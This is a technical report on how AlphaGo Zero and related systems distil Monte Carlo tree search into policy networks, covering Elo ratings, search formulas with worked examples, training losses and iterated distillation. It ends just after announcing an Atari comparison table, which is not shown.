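# Training Monte Carlo Tree Search into Policy Networks: How Much of the Search a Network Can Absorb

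## Policy networks, tree search and Elo ratings

DeepMind introduced the game-playing programs AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero in 2017. AlphaGo Zero plays only Go, while AlphaZero also plays chess and shogi (Japanese chess). Both choose moves by combining a neural network, which evaluates a position, with a tree search, which explores how the game might continue. Both learn by playing against themselves. The program searches before every move, and training then adjusts the network so that the move it proposes without searching comes closer to the search's result. The improved network makes the next searches better, and the cycle repeats for days or weeks.

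This training also yields a network that plays well without search. The full program examined more than a thousand positions before moving, while the network alone produces a move in one step. The network might have learned an enormous stock of patterns associated with good moves. It might also work out future moves internally, in a compressed version of the search that trained it. Most of the evidence comes from Go, chess and Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board.

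### Searching and evaluating

Chess players calculate some things and simply judge others. Klein (2022), in *Neural Networks for Chess*, illustrates the difference with a well-known bishop sacrifice. A player who only judges the position will give White a small edge, because material is equal and White has perhaps a little more space. A player who calculates will see that White's bishop takes a pawn in front of the black king, the king takes the bishop, a knight gives check, and White then either checkmates or wins material, whatever Black tries.

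Players and machines can rarely calculate to the end of the game, so they have to stop at an unfinished position and estimate who is winning. For decades, programs made this estimate using handwritten rules, such as counting pawns. In AlphaZero-style programs, a neural network makes the estimate.

### What goes into the network and what comes out

The network receives a position as a block of numbers. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe AlphaGo Zero's input as 17 grids of 19 by 19 cells, with a one or a zero in each cell. Eight grids mark the current player's stones, now and at each of the seven preceding moves. Another eight do the same for the opponent, and the last grid gives the colour to play. The input includes earlier positions because Go forbids some repeated positions, so the current stones alone do not determine which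 moves are legal.

AlphaGo Zero's network has two outputs. The first is a probability for each of 362 moves, the 361 points of the board plus a pass. The second is a number between −1 and 1 that predicts the result for the player to move. A network that produces the first output is a policy network, and one that produces the second is a value network. Earlier versions of AlphaGo used a separate network for each (Silver and Hassabis, 2017, *AlphaGo Zero*). The two names remain useful because a program can play using either output alone.

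The network turns an input into an output in one forward pass through a fixed series of layers, each of which does a fixed amount of arithmetic. AlphaGo Zero's larger network has 79 layers in its main trunk, followed by 2 more for the policy and 3 for the value. An empty board takes exactly the same amount of computation as a complicated fight over forty stones. A human player who senses trouble can stop and think for twenty minutes, but a single forward pass can't add computation for a hard position. The network has to do all its computation about the future of the game within those layers.

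### What tree search does, and what it costs

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) uses more computation on a move by calling the network many times. It builds a tree, with the current position at the root and possible later positions below it, one simulation at a time (some authors write node, visit or playout). Each simulation starts at the root and follows moves down the tree, preferring those that the policy network rates highly, those that did well in earlier simulations and those that the search has seldom tried. When the simulation reaches a position not yet in the tree, the network evaluates that position once. The search then uses this value to update the average for every move along the path.

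The policy network's probabilities, in their role of steering this process, go by the name of the prior. As simulations accumulate, the search can overrule the prior: a move that looked unpromising may keep returning good values and attract more and more simulations. In competitive play the program chooses the move that received the most. The share of simulations that each move received is also the search target, the set of numbers that the policy network later learns to predict. (The "Monte Carlo" in the name comes from older programs, which estimated a position by playing fast random games from it to the end. AlphaGo Zero dropped the random games and kept the name.)

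Tree search takes a lot of computation. Silver and colleagues used 1,600 simulations for each move of self-play, which took about 0.4 seconds. Each simulation requires one forward pass, unless it reaches a finished game that the rules can score, so a searched move takes on the order of 1,600 times as much computation as the network's first guess. Tournament conditions allow many more simulations per move. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), the paper that introduced AlphaZero, reports that the program searched 80,000 positions a second in chess and 16,000 in Go. At the Go rate, a five-second search covers about 80,000 positions.

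### Two ways of playing without search

Researchers apply the word "searchless" to two different procedures.

In the first, the policy network plays its most probable move after one forward pass. Silver and colleagues call this player the raw neural network, shortened to "raw network" in the rest of this report.

The second procedure uses the value network. The program tries each legal move, evaluates the resulting position, and picks the move that leaves the opponent worst off. This is one-ply value play (a ply is one move by one side). It needs one evaluation per legal move, which is about 30 in a typical chess position. At the start of a game of Go it needs 362, nearly a quarter as many as a 1,600-simulation search. One-ply value play uses the rules of the game to generate the next positions, so it looks ahead explicitly, but only by one move.

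Papers do not always keep this distinction clear. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained chess networks of up to 270 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and describe their play as free of explicit search. Their main model takes a position and one candidate move and predicts how good that move is, so it has to run once for every legal move before choosing. This differs from one-ply value play because the network receives the move rather than the resulting board, but it takes the same amount of computation. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) nevertheless describes the system as one that "predicts a move directly from a board state", and only later adds that it learned a value function. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) uses "searchless" for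 its own model, which outputs the next move.

A network's rating depends on which of its outputs chooses the moves. In a tournament that Ruoss and colleagues ran, AlphaZero's value network, playing one ply deep, finished 215 rating points above its policy network. A claim that a network plays at a given level "without search" is therefore hard to interpret unless the output is specified.

### Elo ratings

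Those points are Elo points, the unit for nearly every measurement of playing strength in this field. The Elo system turns the difference between two players' ratings into a prediction of the score between them. If one player stands d points above the other, the formula is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. Three differences worked out:

| Rating difference d | 10^(−d/400) | Stronger player's expected score |
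|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.562 | 0.640 |
| 400 | 0.1 | 0.909 |
| 2,000 | 0.00001 | 0.99999 |

Every 400 points multiply the odds by ten. At 100 points the weaker player still takes more than a third of the points; at 400 it takes one in eleven; at 2,000 it takes about one in 100,000. The 215 points between AlphaZero's two outputs correspond to an expected score of about 78 per cent. (Silver and colleagues print the formula with the exponential function in place of a power of ten. That version would give 62 per cent for a 200-point gap, whereas they themselves give 75, so the power of ten must be what they meant.)

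Real results depart somewhat from the formula. ChessBase's *The Elo rating system* found that the favourites scored 88.2 per cent in 836 games between players exactly 400 points apart, where the formula predicts 90.9. Under the formula, a score of 88.2 per cent corresponds to a gap of about 350 points. Very large gaps call for more caution, because nobody plays the hundreds of thousands of games needed to test them directly. Raters instead estimate them through players of intermediate strength, adding the gap between A and B to the gap between B and C. The gap of 2,130 points that Silver and colleagues report between AlphaGo Zero with and without its search is an estimate of this kind. It is stronger evidence that the version without search would lose almost every game than it is of the exact frequency.

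Ratings from separate pools of players cannot be compared, because the formula uses only the differences between ratings. Adding 500 points to everybody in a pool would leave every prediction unchanged. The international chess federation, FIDE (2023), calls the scale "an arbitrary one" in its regulations. The scale therefore needs reference points. Silver and colleagues set theirs by holding several older Go programs at ratings from earlier work and by including AlphaGo's matches against two human professionals. They write that without the human games, a bias from self-play makes the ratings unrealistically high.

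The same network can earn very different ratings in different pools of players. Ruoss and colleagues entered their largest network on Lichess, an online chess server, where it earned a rating of 2895 against humans and 2299 against other programs. They suggest several reasons for the 596-point gap. Humans tend to resign lost positions, while programs play on and benefit when the network plays indecisively in a won game. The human and computer pools on Lichess seldom meet, so their scales may have drifted apart. Programs may also punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* reports the 2895 near a rating of 3444 for Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's design, but the 3444 comes from a rating list for computers, so the 549-point difference does not measure how much stronger Leela is.

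### Paying in training or paying in play

Distillation means training a network to reproduce the output of a stronger, slower system. Ruoss and colleagues distilled Stockfish 16, a chess program that uses a fast conventional search. They used it to score about 15 billion position-move pairs at 50 milliseconds each, a total of 8,864 days of computing, and then trained networks to predict the scores. AlphaGo Zero distils its own search into its network, and the search improves along with the network.

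Distillation is one way to amortize computation, which means doing more of it once, in training, so that each later decision needs less. *Stop Regressing* (2024) describes transformers, the type of network behind language models, as "effectively amortizing expensive inference-time computation through distillation". Training compute is all the arithmetic used to produce the network, including the searches during self-play. AlphaGo Zero's first training run took 4.9 million games, with 1,600 simulations before each move. Test-time compute is the arithmetic used to choose a move in actual play. It depends on the size of the network as well as the number of forward passes, so a player without search does not necessarily use little compute. Ruoss and colleagues call their own models impractically slow for computer tournaments.

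They also found that none of the networks they trained to copy Stockfish matched it, and they could not tell whether larger networks would. Experiments can measure how much of a search can move from test time into training, but it is harder to establish what the network does with the part it has absorbed.

### Patterns, look-ahead and internal search

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the policy network of Leela Chess Zero in single forward passes. In one of its puzzles, White's only winning move is knight to g6. Black's only reply is to take the knight with a pawn, and White's rook then moves to h4 and gives checkmate. A raw network that plays the knight move could have arrived at it in several ways.

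It could have used stored pattern knowledge. The network was trained on a vast number of positions, along with the moves that search preferred in them. If sacrifices on g6 tend to work when a rook can reach the h-file and the king has no way out, the network can respond to that arrangement of pieces without computing the rook's later move. Jenner and colleagues give the simpler example of a knight fork, which a network might favour purely for its geometry, since attacking two pieces at once usually helps the player who does it.

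The network could have used look-ahead. In that case, some of the numbers inside it represent the rook's arrival on h4, two moves after the current one, and the network uses them to choose the knight move. If the information about h4 were present but did not affect the output, it would not count as look-ahead.

Or the network could have used internal search, looking ahead along several lines and comparing them. It would represent both the knight sacrifice and some other first move, along with their consequences, and prefer the sacrifice because it leads to a better position. This is a stronger claim, and evidence for look-ahead along one line does not establish it. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, therefore investigates both how many moves ahead Leela's network processes and whether it considers more than one sequence.

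The same network can contain both look-ahead and learned preferences, and the two can favor different moves. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) argues that in one chess network the learned preferences override look-ahead, so a network might represent the winning line and still play another move.

Playing strength alone does not show which mechanism a network uses. Ruoss and colleagues point out that almost every new game soon reaches positions absent from the training data, which rules out a network that merely memorizes positions. A network that relies on patterns is still possible, because it could recognize a fork, for example, in a position it has never seen. To distinguish the mechanisms, an experimenter has to either find positions where they would choose different moves or change the values inside the network that seem to represent a future move and check whether the present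 move changes too.

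## How Monte Carlo tree search improves on the network's own move choice

AlphaGo Zero's raw network and the full program use the same trained weights, so any difference in the moves they choose comes from how the search uses the network's outputs. For every move a in a position s, the search stores the prior P(s,a), the number of simulations that have gone through the move, N(s,a), and the mean value those simulations returned, Q(s,a).

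### One simulation

A simulation starts at the root and selects the move with the largest score:

score(s,a) = Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a))

Here N(s) is the total number of simulations that have gone through the moves from s, and c is a constant. The Q term favours moves that have done well so far. The other term is an exploration bonus, which is large for moves with a high prior. It falls each time the search selects the move, because the move's count is in the denominator, and rises slowly for a neglected move, because each simulation of another move increases √N(s). The prior therefore dominates early in a search, and the values dominate later. How long this shift takes depends on c. Silver and colleagues chose their search settings with an automatic procedure that maximised playing strength.

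The simulation applies the same formula at every position on its way down the tree. When it adds a new position (expansion), the network's value output evaluates that position and its policy output gives the priors for the legal moves. The counts and averages for those moves start at zero.

When the search adjusts the averages on the path back to the root, it reverses the sign of the value at each step, because a position that is good for White is bad for Black. Frankston and Howard (2026), in *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies*, write the adjustment as a running mean: the new Q is the old Q plus (v − Q)/N, where v is the value from the viewpoint of the player who made the move. Suppose the new position is worth +0.4 to White, and Black's last move on the path had averaged −0.1 for Black over four simulations. The fifth simulation contributes −0.4, which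 lowers the average to −0.16. The next time the search reaches these moves, Black's reply will be slightly less attractive for Black, and White's preceding move slightly more attractive for White.

AlphaGo Zero keeps the part of the tree below the move it plays, so the next search starts with some of its work already done.

### Ten simulations worked through

In an example position with three legal moves, the policy network gives A a prior of 0.60, B 0.25 and C 0.15, so the raw network would play A. For simplicity, every simulation through a given move returns the same value, which is 0 for A, +0.5 for B and −0.5 for C from the viewpoint of the player to move. In a real search, each simulation reaches a different position and the values vary. The example also uses c = 1, gives unvisited moves a value of 0, and starts after the network has evaluated the root.

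| Simulation | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Selected | Counts afterwards (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | A | 1, 0, 0 |
| 2 | 0.300 | 0.250 | 0.150 | A | 2, 0, 0 |
| 3 | 0.283 | 0.354 | 0.212 | B | 2, 1, 0 |
| 4 | 0.346 | 0.717 | 0.260 | B | 2, 2, 0 |
| 5 | 0.400 | 0.667 | 0.300 | B | 2, 3, 0 |
| 6 | 0.447 | 0.640 | 0.335 | B | 2, 4, 0 |
| 7 | 0.490 | 0.622 | 0.367 | B | 2, 5, 0 |
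| 8 | 0.529 | 0.610 | 0.397 | B | 2, 6, 0 |
| 9 | 0.566 | 0.601 | 0.424 | B | 2, 7, 0 |
| 10 | 0.600 | 0.594 | 0.450 | A | 3, 7, 0 |

All the scores in the first row are zero because N(s) is zero, so the search breaks the tie by selecting the move with the highest prior. By the third simulation, A's bonus has shrunk enough that the search tries B. B returns +0.5, which raises its score sharply, and the search selects it seven times in a row. Over those simulations B's bonus shrinks and A's grows, until A scores slightly higher and is selected in the tenth.

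The final visit shares are 30 per cent for A, 70 per cent for B and zero for C. The program would play B, to which the network gave a prior of 0.25. Sampling a move from the priors gives an expected value of 0.60 × 0 + 0.25 × 0.5 − 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.05. Sampling from the visit shares raises this to 0.35.

### Why the visit shares are usually better

The network produces the prior from the root position alone, but the values come from positions further down the tree, where some of the consequences are already on the board, such as a lost piece or a dead group of stones. Recognising a lost position is often easier than foreseeing it, and the search uses the network for the easier task many times.

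Silver and colleagues call the search a policy improvement operator, a term from reinforcement learning. *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (Oren, Vadocz and colleagues, 2026) defines such an operator as a procedure that turns any non-optimal policy into one that does at least as well from every position and better from at least one. A standard theorem guarantees that a new policy is an improvement if it shifts probability towards moves with higher Q(s,a), where Q(s,a) is the exact expected result of making move a in position s and then following the old policy for the rest of the game. The theorem doesn't give the size of the improvement.

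Two decades before AlphaGo Zero, Tesauro and Galperin (1996), in *On-line Policy Improvement using Monte-Carlo Search*, measured how much search improves on a player's own move choice in backgammon. For each legal move, their program played out many games with random dice, using a fixed "base player" for both sides, and then chose the move with the best average result. It used no tree and no prior. They tested base players ranging from one that moved at random to TD-Gammon, Tesauro's strong backgammon network, and measured each player's error as the average number of points it lost per move on about 800 test positions.

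| Base player | Error alone | Error with Monte Carlo search | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 0.330 | 0.131 | 2.5 |
| Simple linear network | 0.040 | 0.0124 | 3.2 |
| The same network with added noise | 0.0665 | 0.0175 | 3.8 |
| Linear network with extra inputs | 0.0291 | 0.00749 | 3.9 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 0.0152 | 0.00318 | 4.8 |
| TD-Gammon, 80 hidden units | 0.0120 | 0.00181 | 6.6 |

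The search cut the error of every base player by more than half. In complete games against TD-Gammon, the simple linear network lost 0.52 points per game on its own and was about even with search. The ratio tends to rise with the strength of the base player, but the last row is doubtful because Tesauro and Galperin graded the test positions using games played out by the same TD-Gammon network. They warn against trusting that result fully. The two larger networks were too slow to finish their games, so the program stopped after 7 or 11 steps and used the network's own estimate of the position, much as AlphaGo Zero does.

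Searching with a random player still left an error of 0.131, more than three times that of the simple linear network without search. The playouts showed how each move would turn out if both sides then played at random, which is useful but not what a good player needs to know.

A tree search can do better because it also improves the choice of later moves. Frankston and Howard illustrate this with a small one-player game. Going left ends the game with a reward of 1. Going right leads to a second choice, where left gives −3 and right gives 2. If the later move is random, going right is worth −0.5 on average, so the player should go left. Their version of tree search starts from the same even priors but shifts almost all the probability at the second choice to the move that gives 2. The value of going right rises to about 1.98, and the search recommends it with a probability of 98.4 per cent.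 In a two-player game, the same process finds the opponent's strong replies, so a move that works only against a blunder gets a lower value.

### When the search makes the choice worse

This improvement depends on accurate value estimates. Suppose that B in the worked example is a losing move worth −0.5, but the value network gives it +0.5. The ten simulations run as before, and B still receives 70 per cent of the visits. The true expected result of following the visit shares is now −0.35, against −0.20 for the priors, and the program plays B where the raw network would have played the harmless A. More simulations help if the network evaluates the positions further down the line correctly. If it makes the same error in all of them, more simulations only increase B's share of the visits.

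Oren and colleagues propose giving less weight to noisier estimates of a move's advantage over the current policy. They multiply each estimate by τ²/(τ² + σ²), where σ² is the variance of the estimate's error and τ² is the spread they expect among the true advantages. This factor is 1 for an exact estimate and approaches 0 as the error variance grows. They report better aggregate results in tests that included chess and Go on a 9 by 9 board. However, the derivation assumes that the errors average out to zero, which is not true of a network that consistently overrates one kind of position.

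The search can miss a good move with a tiny prior even when every value is correct. While a move is unvisited, its score is c · P · √N. If the leading move has a value of q, the unvisited move cannot overtake it until N exceeds (q/(c·P))². With c = 1 and q = 0.5, a move with a prior of 0.01 requires more than 2,500 simulations before the search first tries it, and a move with a prior of 0.001 requires more than 250,000. AlphaGo Zero used 1,600 simulations for each training move. In the worked example, the search would not try C until about the seventeenth simulation, so the table after ten simulations would be the same even if C were a sacrifice worth +0.9.

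The value assumed for unvisited moves also affects how soon the search tries them. AlphaGo Zero uses zero, the middle of its scale from −1 to 1, so in a bad position untried moves look better than those already tested, and the search soon tries them. *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka, Guez and colleagues, 2022) describes the search with values from 0 to 1, and unvisited moves again count as zero. On that scale zero is the worst possible result, so the search is slower to try new moves.

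Silver and colleagues compensated for tiny priors during self-play by adding random noise at the root. Each move's working prior was 75 per cent of the network's probability plus 25 per cent of a random distribution that tends to put most of its weight on a few moves. If the noise gives 0.4 to a move with a prior of 0.001, its working prior becomes about 0.10, and the threshold falls from 250,000 simulations to about 25. Over many games, most moves get a boost like this. But Danihelka and colleagues point out that the noise can make an already excellent policy worse, so improvement isn't guaranteed.

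A very small simulation budget can make the search choose moves less well than the network's priors alone. If the search in the worked example stops after two simulations, both have gone to A. A then has 100 per cent of the visits, and the expected result is 0, slightly below the 0.05 of the untouched priors. A network trained on these visit shares would learn to stop playing B, the best move on the board, because the search never tried it.

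### What the visit shares approximate

DeepMind's researchers had arrived at the selection formula largely by trial, and it was not obvious why counting visits should give a good policy. Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, found that the visit shares approximately solve a well-defined problem. Out of all the ways to distribute probability y over the legal moves, find the one that maximises

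Σ Q(a) · y(a) − λ · KL(P, y), with λ = c · √N / (|A| + N)

The sum is the expected value of playing according to y. KL(P, y) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ P(a) · log(P(a)/y(a)), which is zero when y equals the prior and grows as the two diverge. |A| is the number of legal moves. The best policy balances expected value against closeness to the prior, and a larger λ keeps it closer to the prior. λ shrinks roughly as 1/√N, so a longer search can move further from the network's prior.

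The exact solution is

y(a) = λ · P(a) / (α − Q(a))

where α is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. For the worked example after ten simulations, λ is √10/13, or about 0.243, and α comes out at about 0.588. In their analysis Grill and colleagues add one extra visit to every move's count, to avoid dividing by zero, so the table gives the shares both ways.

| Move | Prior | Visit share | Visit share with one extra per move | Exact solution |
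|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.308 | 0.248 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.615 | 0.690 |
| C | 0.15 | 0 | 0.077 | 0.062 |

Even ten simulations come fairly close to the exact solution. Frankston and Howard give a simple explanation. If the "1 +" is dropped from the selection formula, the exact solution is the policy that makes every move's score equal to α. The search always sends the next simulation to the move with the highest score, which lowers that move's bonus, so it keeps levelling the scores. Grill and colleagues prove that the selected move's share of the simulations is always at or below its exact probability.

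The accuracy of the approximation depends on the number of simulations, N, relative to the number of moves, |A|. In the simplified case where the exact solution stays fixed during the search, Grill and colleagues show that no move's share is off by more than (|A| − 1)/(|A| + N). With the 362 moves of an empty Go board and 1,600 simulations, this limit is 0.18. With 16 simulations it is 0.96, which allows almost any error.

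Grill and colleagues argue for computing the exact solution from the Q values instead of counting visits. When a simulation finds a strong line, the exact solution reflects it immediately, whereas the visit counts need many more simulations to do so. They tested the idea on MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero, which learns its own model of how the game responds to its actions. On the video game Ms. Pac-Man, which has at most 18 actions, the modified program clearly outperformed the original with 5 simulations per move, and the two performed similarly from about 24 upwards. At 5 simulations, most of the gain came from training the network on the exact solution instead of the visit shares. They did not test board games, but they expected the gains to carry over to AlphaZero because it searches in the same way.

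### A guarantee for small budgets

The exact solution still needs a value for every move, including those the search never tried. Danihelka and colleagues start with an example where this matters, in which three moves have values of 0, 0 and 1 and the policy network gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Sampling a move from the policy gives an average value of 0.2. A search with two simulations that examines the two most probable moves and picks the better one gets 0, because it never tries the third.

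Their repair is to choose the moves to examine at random, in a particular way. The program draws a random number g(a) for each move from the Gumbel distribution and adds it to the network's logit for that move (the logit is the raw output that the network converts into a probability). It then examines the n moves with the highest totals. This procedure, the Gumbel-Top-k trick, draws n different moves according to the policy, and the move with the single highest total is an ordinary random draw from the policy. After finding the value q(a) of each of the n moves, the program plays the one with the largest

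g(a) + logit(a) + σ(q(a))

where σ is any increasing function.

The proof of improvement is short. Without the last term, the program would play the move with the highest total, which amounts to playing at random from the policy network. Adding σ(q(a)) can change that choice only in favour of a move with a higher value. So for every draw of the random numbers the result is at least as good as the policy's own move, and the same holds on average:

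E[q(chosen move)] ≥ Σ P(a) · q(a)

Both steps must use the same random numbers. In the three-move case, two draws include the third move about 49 per cent of the time. If σ weights the values heavily enough to determine the choice, the expected result rises from 0.2 to 0.49, still with only two simulations. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that such a provable improvement is unusual among MCTS variants. The guarantee holds only if the program evaluates the moves correctly, so a misleading value network can make this search fail too.

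When the search can run more than one simulation per move, Danihelka and colleagues eliminate moves in rounds. With 200 simulations and 16 sampled moves, the search divides about 50 simulations among all 16, drops the worse half, divides another 50 among the remaining 8, and continues until one move is left. The usual selection formula keeps returning to the current favourite because it treats every simulation at the root as if its result counted. But only the final choice counts at the root, so a simulation is more useful when it helps separate the close contenders.

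Danihelka and colleagues also change the policy network's training target. *MiniZero* (2023) explains that visit shares cannot serve as the target when the search has sampled only a handful of moves. Their method instead assigns each unvisited move an estimate of the policy's average value, then raises the probability of moves that did better than this average and lowers that of moves that did worse. The probabilities of unvisited moves stay in the same proportion to one another, so the network does not learn to avoid a move merely because the search ran out of simulations.

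Both versions of MuZero were trained on 9 by 9 Go with between 2 and 200 simulations per move, and the resulting players were all tested with 800 simulations per move. The standard version failed to learn with 16 simulations or fewer, while the Gumbel version learned reliably with 2. On the full 19 by 19 board with 400 simulations per move, where standard MuZero already works very well, the Gumbel version matched or exceeded it.

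## How the search result is trained into the network

After each search during self-play, AlphaGo Zero stores the position s and the visit shares π. At the end of the game it adds the result z, which is +1 for positions where the eventual winner was to move and −1 for the rest. Training adjusts the network so that, given s alone, its move probabilities come closer to π and its predicted result comes closer to z.

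### The loss

Silver and colleagues express both aims in a single number, the loss, which is lower when the network's outputs fit the stored data better:

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) · log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

Here v is the predicted result, p(a) is the network's probability for move a, and θ is all the network's weights. Training computes how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, then shifts the weights slightly in the direction that reduces it.

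The first term is the squared error of the predicted result. If the network predicts 0.2 and the player to move wins, the error is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. If the player loses, it is (−1 − 0.2)² = 1.44. The network can't bring this term to zero, because similar positions lead to wins in some games and losses in others. If the player to move wins 70 per cent of the games from positions that the network can't tell apart and loses the rest, the average error is lowest when v is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

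The second term is the cross-entropy between the visit shares and the network's probabilities. It is large when the network gives a low probability to a move that the search visited often.

The third term is the sum of the squares of all the weights, multiplied by a small constant, c = 0.0001. It discourages large weights, which makes it harder for the network to fit chance details of particular games.

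In the ten-simulation example, the network gave moves A, B and C probabilities of 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15, and the search ended with visit shares of 0.30, 0.70 and 0. The cross-entropy is

−0.30 · ln 0.60 − 0.70 · ln 0.25 ≈ 0.15 + 0.97 = 1.12 nats

A nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms. A network that reproduced the visit shares exactly would still have a cross-entropy of 0.61 nats, because the target spreads its weight over two moves. The other 0.51 nats are the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the network's probabilities from the target, and training can remove only this part.

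The network computes its probabilities from logits. The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to each logit is p(a) − π(a), and a training step moves the logit in the opposite direction. The last column below shows the effect of subtracting the whole gradient from the logits once.

| Move | Network's probability | Visit share | Gradient on the logit | Probability after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
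| A | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.70 | −0.45 | 0.41 |
| C | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.13 |

C becomes less likely even though the search never tried it.

In practice, training cannot adjust the logits of one position separately, because it changes weights that the network uses for every position. An update for one position therefore also affects the network's choices in similar positions. This lets the network generalise, but it can also disturb what the network had learned about other positions.

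### What the target leaves out

Each training example contains only the position, the share of visits each move received at the root, and the result of the game. Training makes no further use of the search tree, the lines it explored or the values of the moves.

In the chess puzzle with the knight sacrifice on g6, a successful search would give most of its visits to the knight move. The training target would record that preference, but not the rook move to h4 that makes the sacrifice work. The network has to predict the knight move from the position alone, and the loss is equally low whether it does so by recognising a pattern or by calculating the mate.

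The visit shares also don't show how much better one move is than another. A move can receive 70 per cent of the visits because the network already favoured it and the search found nothing better, or because the network gave it a low probability but the search found it was very strong. *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* points out that the shares are coarse too, because each is a ratio of whole numbers. With ten simulations, they can change only in steps of ten percentage points.

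The search also estimates the root position's value, but AlphaGo Zero does not use this estimate as a training target. Other programs do, either directly or as part of the value target, as *Particle Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) describes. The estimate is less noisy than the result of a single game, but that result is determined by the rules, while the estimate is affected by the value network's errors.

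Training a policy on more of the search tree can make it better at guiding later searches. *Long-Horizon Multi-Object Rearrangement via Distilled Tree Search over Continuous Actions* (2026) applies tree search to robots that have to move several objects into place. When the policy was trained only on the steps of successful plans, later searches using it succeeded 32.3 per cent of the time. Training on every feasible step in the tree raised this to 52.8 per cent, because the trees also contained partial plans that made good progress. These figures don't show whether the policy would also act better without search.

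### How repeated rounds extend the search

AlphaGo Zero runs self-play, training and testing at the same time. In each iteration, the best network so far plays 25,000 games against itself, searching before every move. For the first 30 moves of a game, it varies its play by picking moves at random in proportion to how often the search visited them. After that, it plays the most visited move. Training draws batches of 2,048 positions at random from the latest 500,000 games. After every 1,000 batches, the new network plays 400 games against the current best, with search on both sides, and takes over self-play if it wins more than 55 per cent. An equally strong network would pass this test by luck about one time in fifty.

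The new network supplies better priors and values to the next searches, and their visit shares become the next training targets. In a toy model of this process, each search looks exactly three moves ahead and the network starts untrained. The first searches find the right move only when the game ends within three moves, and the network learns those positions. In the second round, a search that starts six moves from the end reaches positions that the network now evaluates correctly, so it finds the right move there too. After ten rounds, the network can pick the right move thirty moves from the end, although no search has looked more than three moves ahead. With three plausible moves at each turn, a single thirty-move search would have to cover about 200 trillion lines.

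This assumes that the network absorbs everything the search finds. Suppose instead that it retains only a fraction r of the distance. If the network can handle positions d moves from the end before a round, and the search adds h moves, then afterwards it can handle

d(new) = r · (d + h)

For r below 1, the distance approaches a limit of r · h / (1 − r). The table shows the results for h = 3.

| Fraction retained, r | After 1 round | After 10 rounds | After 50 rounds | Limit |
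|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3.0 | 30.0 | 150.0 | none |
| 0.9 | 2.7 | 17.6 | 26.9 | 27 |
| 0.8 | 2.4 | 10.7 | 12.0 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3 |

At the limit, each round of training loses as much as the search adds. A small improvement in imitation can therefore have a large effect over many rounds. Raising r from 0.8 to 0.9 more than doubles the limit, although it raises the result of the first round only from 2.4 to 2.7.

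Knowledge of a real game such as Go does not lie along a single scale of distance, and r would depend on the size of the network, the amount of data and the kind of position. False evaluations can also spread backwards through the rounds, as correct ones do. But the two quantities in the model correspond to real limits on learning. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) explains that the gap between the network and the searching player limits how much a round can gain, and the accuracy of the imitation determines how much of that gain the next network gets.

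The order in which AlphaGo Zero learned Go may reflect the same process. After three hours of training it concentrated on capturing stones, like a human beginner, and by 19 hours it had grasped the basics of territory and of keeping groups alive. But it understood ladders only much later, which surprised Silver and colleagues because human players learn them early. A ladder is a capturing sequence that can run across the whole board, so its outcome may lie dozens of moves ahead. The toy model predicts that a network would start learning such a tactic late, though the delay could have other explanations.

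### Comparison with policy iteration

The loop is an approximate form of policy iteration, an algorithm that alternates between two steps. Policy evaluation computes the expected result of following the current policy from every position. Policy improvement then changes the policy to choose the move with the best value in each position. If a game has finitely many positions and both steps are exact, no round makes the policy worse from any position, and the process ends with an optimal policy.

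In AlphaGo Zero, search improves the policy, and the results of games played with search evaluate the improved policy. Exact policy iteration would need a separate entry for every position, which is impossible in Go, so Silver and colleagues train the network to approximate both the improved policy and the results of its games. The toy model's losses occur in this approximation.

Improvement is guaranteed only when the values are exact, so AlphaGo Zero's steady progress is an experimental result. Earlier research had suggested that self-play might oscillate or that the network might forget what it had learned, but Silver and colleagues saw neither.

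"Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge" also identifies a simpler precursor, classification-based reinforcement learning. In this method, a program chooses moves by playouts, much as Tesauro and Galperin's did in backgammon, then trains a policy to predict those choices and uses it in the next playouts. AlphaGo Zero uses a tree search instead of playouts, and trains its policy to predict a distribution over moves rather than a single chosen move.

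### One round of distillation in Atari games

In *Deep Learning for Real-Time Atari Game Play Using Offline Monte-Carlo Tree Search Planning* (2014), Guo, Singh and colleagues trained networks to copy UCT, an older form of MCTS that uses no neural network. They did not feed the trained networks back into the search. For most games, UCT simulated 10,000 continuations of up to 300 steps before each action. This took seconds per action, while the trained network took about a ten-thousandth of a second.

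The experiment compared three ways of training the network. In the first, the network learned to predict the value the search gave to every action. In the second, it learned to predict only the action the search chose. Both used 800 games played by the search. The third method also used the chosen action, but after the first 200 games the partly trained network did most of the playing, while the search supplied the action to learn for each situation. This interleaved training deals with a common weakness of imitation, which is that a network trained only on its teacher's games has no examples of how to recover from its own mistakes.

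The table compares the search with the two networks trained on its chosen actions, when each network always takes its highest-rated action.

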